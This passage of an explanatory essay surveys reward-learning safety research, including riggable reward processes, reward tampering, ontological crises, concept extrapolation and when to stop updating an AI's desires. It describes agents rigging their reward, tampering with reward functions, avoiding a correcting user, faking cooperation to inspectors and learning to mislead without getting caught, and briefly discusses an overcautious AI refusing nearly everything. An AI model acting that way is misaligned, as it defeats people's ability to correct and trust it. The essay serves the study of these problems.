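The sample must include rejected plans because a classifier that rejects every locker also blocks the deliveries that could prove it wrong, as the veto on bins does. Staff can still inspect a locker and label it.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, tested a loop of this kind on simulated robots and cars. The system had to learn what counted as unsafe from comparisons between pairs of runs and from labels marking each run safe or unsafe. A program that knew the true costs answered the queries in place of people. The team used 18,000 of its 20,000 queries on recorded runs before training the policy, and the other 2,000 on runs the policy produced during training.

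They argue that models trained on comparisons tend to underestimate average cost, because a robot that hits one obstacle often goes on to hit several more. A model can rank the runs correctly without learning how much worse the worst ones are. Their method therefore trains the model to score unsafe runs above a positive margin instead of just above zero. During the online stage, the system adjusts this margin by comparing the share of recent runs labelled unsafe with the share the model classifies as unsafe. If 15% of the runs are labelled unsafe but the model classifies only 10% that way, it is underestimating the risk.

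The table compares the full method with a version that stopped updating the cost model after the offline stage.

| Task | Limit on cost | Cost, offline only | Cost, with updates | Reward, offline only | Reward, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 20 | 22.7 | 18.5 | 24.8 | 23.4 |
| Push an object to a target | 35 | 37.5 | 34.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Updating brought the average cost below the limit in both tasks but reduced the reward by 6% in one and 15% in the other. The improvement on the pushing task is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the evidence comes mainly from the other task. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of fresh labels from that of adjusting the margin. Real designers would have a harder time, since these labels contained no mistakes and the recorded runs came from a policy trained on the true costs. A model can also match the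 overall share of unsafe runs without correctly identifying which runs are unsafe.

### Four rounds of retraining

Repeating the loop brings diminishing returns. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round, a seven-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of the language model's latest answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much smaller reward model learned from these comparisons.

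Optimising the language model against the first round's reward model drove its true score below zero once it had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained with every method the researchers tried.

Training each new reward model on the labels from every round worked better than using only the latest labels or a sample of fixed size, but the amount of training required grows with each round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked no better than using the newest one when the models were small, but almost as well as training on all the labels when they were larger.

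Restarting the language model every round from a copy saved before any optimisation was the most reliable option, although it discarded anything useful the model had learned. When each round continued from the last, the model over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average true score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds, which Wolf and colleagues attribute to its outputs becoming too uniform. A better concept model doesn't necessarily undo what the planner learned from a worse one, so the company should keep an old copy of the planner as well as the old labels.

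### Asking the convenient parent

In both sets of experiments, the policy could change which cases came up for labelling but could not influence the judge. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when an agent pursues a reward while learning it from answers that the agent can affect.

In the paper's main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent they ask recommends. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child expects a reward of 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. Suppose the child already knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father will say "doctor". Asking teaches the child nothing, but the choice of parent determines the career, so a child who maximises reward asks the mother.

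Now suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. But asking her is worse by both standards, since it gives 9 instead of 10 if banking is right and 0 instead of 1 if medicine is right. The child accepts this certain loss to choose which standard applies. A parcel planner could do the same if each depot labels its own doubtful drops and the planner knows which depot has the more lenient staff.

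Let $h$ be a complete history of actions and observations, and $P(R\mid h)$ the probability that the learning process gives to reward function $R$ after that history. The process is *riggable* if the agent's policy $\pi$ can change the reward function that it expects to learn:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R.$$

It is *uninfluenceable* if the probabilities can be written as

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h),$$

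where $\mu$ is a possible environment. In an uninfluenceable process, facts about the environment determine which reward function is right, and the agent's history only provides evidence about those facts. An uninfluenceable process can't be riggable, but a process can be influenceable without being riggable.

| What the child believes | Chance of hearing "banker" from the mother | From the father | Type of learning |
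|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | Influenceable but not riggable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents' answers are independent, the child can't improve the odds of hearing "banker". But whenever the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still determines the career, so the answer isn't a fact about the world that the child discovers.

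This weaker form of influence can also be harmful. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent is rewarded when White wins or when Black wins, and the agent is meant to play the side it is rewarded for. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward without changing the side it will play. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process isn't riggable. The agent reverses the reward anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

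Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid where every step reduced the reward by 0.1 and the mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking either of them. It remained undecided between the careers, collected the banker's money and valued the result at 4.9. Judged by the mother's answer, it scored −0.1, while an agent that acted on what she would have said scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but averaged 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer, compared with 5.0 for the other agent. A planner that expects unwelcome labels may similarly avoid situations where people collect them.

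### What it costs to rule out rigging

If you tell an agent to maximise whatever reward somebody will write on a note an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. If you use a note written an hour ago instead, the agent can't change it. You can also use the note that somebody would have written if you had never switched the agent on. The agent may still forge a note, but the forgery isn't evidence of what that person would have written.

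This last instruction is the *counterfactual* method, and Armstrong and his co-authors show that it can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Designers choose a fixed default policy, and the agent pursues the reward function that people would have settled on if the agent had followed that policy. The designers have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". A process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

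*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out another drawback. A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. The parcel company labels recycling bins as unsafe because its planner has started using them. If its careful drivers had kept choosing the drops, the question might never have come up, so the counterfactual planner could ignore the new labels. The agent also still has a reason to seek information about what people want, and in an extreme case it might interrogate them.

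The company can reduce the planner's influence without a full counterfactual method. It can decide in advance who labels the drops and how to sample them, and prevent the planner from choosing or contacting the labellers. It can also retrain the classifier while the planner is switched off. The planner would still affect which drops occur, but it would have fewer ways to affect how each one is judged.

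### Judging a change by the current model

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent adds up the rewards that it will receive at each future step. If it can change its reward function, it may therefore gain by installing an easier one. One remedy, which also underlies Hibbard's proof that his agent would leave its utility function alone, is to have the agent score the future with the reward function that it has now:

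$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

Here $k$ is the current step, $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $\Theta_t$ contains the reward function's settings at that step.

The same rule can make a necessary correction look harmful. With a limit of 0.10, the van planner uses recycling bins, which have a reward of 20 and an estimated harm of 0.05. A corrected model would block the bins, so the planner would use sheltered porches instead, which have a reward of 8 and an estimated harm of 0.09. The correction would make deliveries slower and more dangerous by the current model's estimates, but it would actually reduce the harm from 0.90 to 0.10.

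Whether an agent resists correction depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid in which an agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the function. The agent can also walk onto tiles that change the reward function directly.

- An ordinary agent makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both.
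- An agent that judges by its current function, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges by its current function, but plans as if it would always pursue that function, doesn't avoid the user. It gets corrected and collects diamonds.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls agents "realistic" if they take account of changes to their reward function and "ignorant" if they don't. An ignorant agent has no reason to resist correction, but it also has no reason to protect a good reward function from accidents. It may waste effort, for example by moving rocks into the goal area and then removing them to make room for diamonds when its reward function changes. The argument that ignorant agents won't resist correction assumes that the reward function affects the world only through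 the agent's actions. If people can inspect the function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

Everitt and his co-authors suggest combining this kind of ignorance with uninfluenceable learning. The agent would plan for what it might learn about people's wishes, but would have no reason to stop people from replacing a faulty learning process. This seems the best of their options for a designer who expects to make mistakes, though the paper leaves practical algorithms to future work.

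Hibbard's 2014 design redefines the agent's utility function at regular intervals, whether or not the current function favours the change. He thought that an AI acting on outdated values was a bigger risk than letting its values change, and asked whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. Like Armstrong, he considered letting the people whom the AI already recognises as human decide who else should count. He acknowledged that the scheduled change conflicts with maximising the current function's expected utility. An agent that foresees the change may therefore have a reason to prevent it.

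### When the world model changes

The company can retrain its classifier on new photographs because a photograph of a doorstep is still the same kind of input. In an ontological crisis, the AI's new model of the world may not contain the things its goal refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't treat atoms as clearly defined objects, it can no longer apply the definition directly.

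He proposed a method for translating the goal automatically and tested it on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and wants to be in the one at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that there are five cells. The method looks for two translations, one from the new states to the old ones and one back, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions. For example, translating a new state into the old model, moving left there and translating back should give nearly the same result as moving left in the new model.

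A search from ten random starting points found several solutions. The best one matched the two ends correctly, matched the new second and fourth cells to the old second and third, and split the new middle cell about equally between those two old cells. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other cell had a value of 0, as expected.

But suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the old third cell. Under the same translation, the new fourth cell would be worth 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is correct if its designers meant "one step from the right-hand end" and wrong if they meant "third from the left", and neither model contains information about which they meant. de Blanc described the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

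A smaller change can also break a concept model that reads an AI's internal state. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one world model stores 90% confidence in a fact as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor stores the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If the fact is that a drop is safe, a frozen check that reads the first number will start approving unsafe drops and rejecting safe ones, although nothing outside the AI has changed. The company should keep its original photographs and labels, run them through each new world model, and refit the check if its verdicts change. This test won't detect changes that affect only kinds of cases missing from the original photographs.

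### Generating several extensions

Armstrong's later work starts from the possibility that several extensions of a concept fit the old data equally well. He told AXRP that goals break down when features that used to occur together no longer do, which he calls *model splintering*. His response, *concept extrapolation*, is to generate several candidate extensions and either ask a person to choose or act in a way that is reasonable under all of them.

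One test used pictures of faces. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face had the word "happy" written on it and every other face had "sad". In new, unlabelled pictures, the word didn't always match the expression. The system had to produce one classifier that went by the expression and another that went by the word, both of which were right about all the labelled pictures.

A simpler test used pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other, with two zeros labelled "zero" and two ones labelled "one". People see a top digit and a bottom digit, but a classifier could rely on any of hundreds of curves. If the unlabelled pictures include a zero above a one, the useful candidate rules are to classify by the top digit or by the bottom digit. Other rules become useful if the pictures instead join the left half of one digit to the right half of another. The unlabelled pictures therefore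 show which distinctions the old labels left open.

*CoinRun* (2023) applied the idea to the platform game in which agents had learned to go right instead of getting the coin. Its agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then continued learning, without reward information, on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent identified two candidate goals and received one extra bit of information indicating which was correct. It then went back for the coin in a situation where an ordinary agent got stuck. A "prudent" version, which never received that bit, maximised the average of the two goals.

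Designers can also fix this problem by varying the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that agents made the mistake less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to later find it anywhere in the level. But those designers knew that the coin's position was the feature to vary. Concept extrapolation is more useful when designers discover the ambiguity only after training.

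Choosing between two candidates takes one yes-or-no answer, and choosing among a thousand takes about ten if each answer halves the list. If nobody is available to answer, the system can combine the candidates. Armstrong suggested adding the logarithms of their scores, which penalises a plan that does very badly on any one of them.

Suppose every safe porch in the company's data was both dry and hidden from the street. In the city, a lobby scores 1.0 for dryness and 0.3 for being hidden, while a concierge's cupboard scores 0.6 for both. Averaging the scores ranks the lobby higher, by 0.65 to 0.60, but summing their logarithms ranks the cupboard higher, by −1.02 to −1.20.

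Summing the logarithms of the candidates' scores fails if the candidates are opposites. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, imagined a concept that keeps its usual meaning until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and then reverses. If one candidate gives a plan a score of $p$ and the other gives it $1-p$, the sum is highest at $p=0.5$, so the company would prefer drops that are half safe. Armstrong replied that people should ignore such reversals unless there is some evidence for them, and that his method of combining candidates was only a placeholder. His answer is sensible for the blockchain example, but it relies on people to judge which candidates are worth considering.

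The right extension may also be missing from the list. The system finds candidates by looking for features that sometimes occur separately in its data, but some features may have always occurred together. If every smiling person in the data is happy, the system may not separate smiling from happiness until someone invents a drug that causes smiling without happiness, and an AI optimising for smiles might be the first to try this.

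Armstrong is hopeful even about this case. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the best-fitting hypothesis is that the videos themselves are what matters. He believes real human happiness fits almost as well, since it explains the videos much better than, say, stock prices do. Designers could then rule out the first hypothesis and find the one they want among the next-best fits. He said he had not proved this, and the tests above don't settle it, because in them people could easily tell which candidates mattered.

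### Stopping too early or too late

Byrnes, whose proposal for "human flourishing" used labelled videos, has described deciding when to stop updating as a choice between two dangers. In the AI he has in mind, one learning process improves the world model and another adjusts the AI's desires to fit its rewards. The first process has to continue if the AI is to be useful, but designers could pause the second.

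If they let it run too long, which he calls *over-sculpting*, the AI's desires come to match every error in the reward function. An AI rewarded for human approval might eventually want to force people to approve. *Under-sculpting* means stopping too early. The AI's desires then rest on fuzzy concepts, such as its idea of human flourishing, and parts of a concept may conflict in situations the AI has never encountered. The result also depends on which desires the AI happened to acquire first.

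Early stopping works best when a learner picks up the intended concept first and the loopholes later, but there may be no good moment to stop between the two. Byrnes doubts that "don't mislead people" is simpler than "don't get caught misleading people". He expects an AI to learn the second one first, because people's annoyance when they catch it provides immediate feedback. An AI might also stop the updates itself, as a person avoids cigarettes so as not to start wanting them. Whether this helps or does harm depends on whether its desires are good at that point.

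One reader objected that Anthropic's Claude Opus already reasons well about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes agreed that current language models are mostly fine, which he attributed to their imitation of human writing, but he expects reinforcement learning to have more influence on future systems. He added that questions about strange futures may be more familiar to these models than they seem, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

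Acting cautiously in unfamiliar cases helps only if the AI can still do its job. Byrnes expects that if it refuses nearly everything, programmers will keep turning down its caution until the AI is useful, and nobody knows whether the remaining caution will be enough. The AI can avoid some of these refusals by asking for help, but only if someone can answer.

He is more interested in pausing updates selectively. On his account of the brain, people learn compassion mainly from being with other people in person. They don't unlearn it from the many times they could hurt someone far away without consequences for themselves, because the brain stops updating that model when nobody is there. The parcel company could copy this by updating its model of a safe place only from drops that staff have checked in person. An empty complaints log would then leave the model unchanged, however many parcels the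 planner had put in recycling bins.
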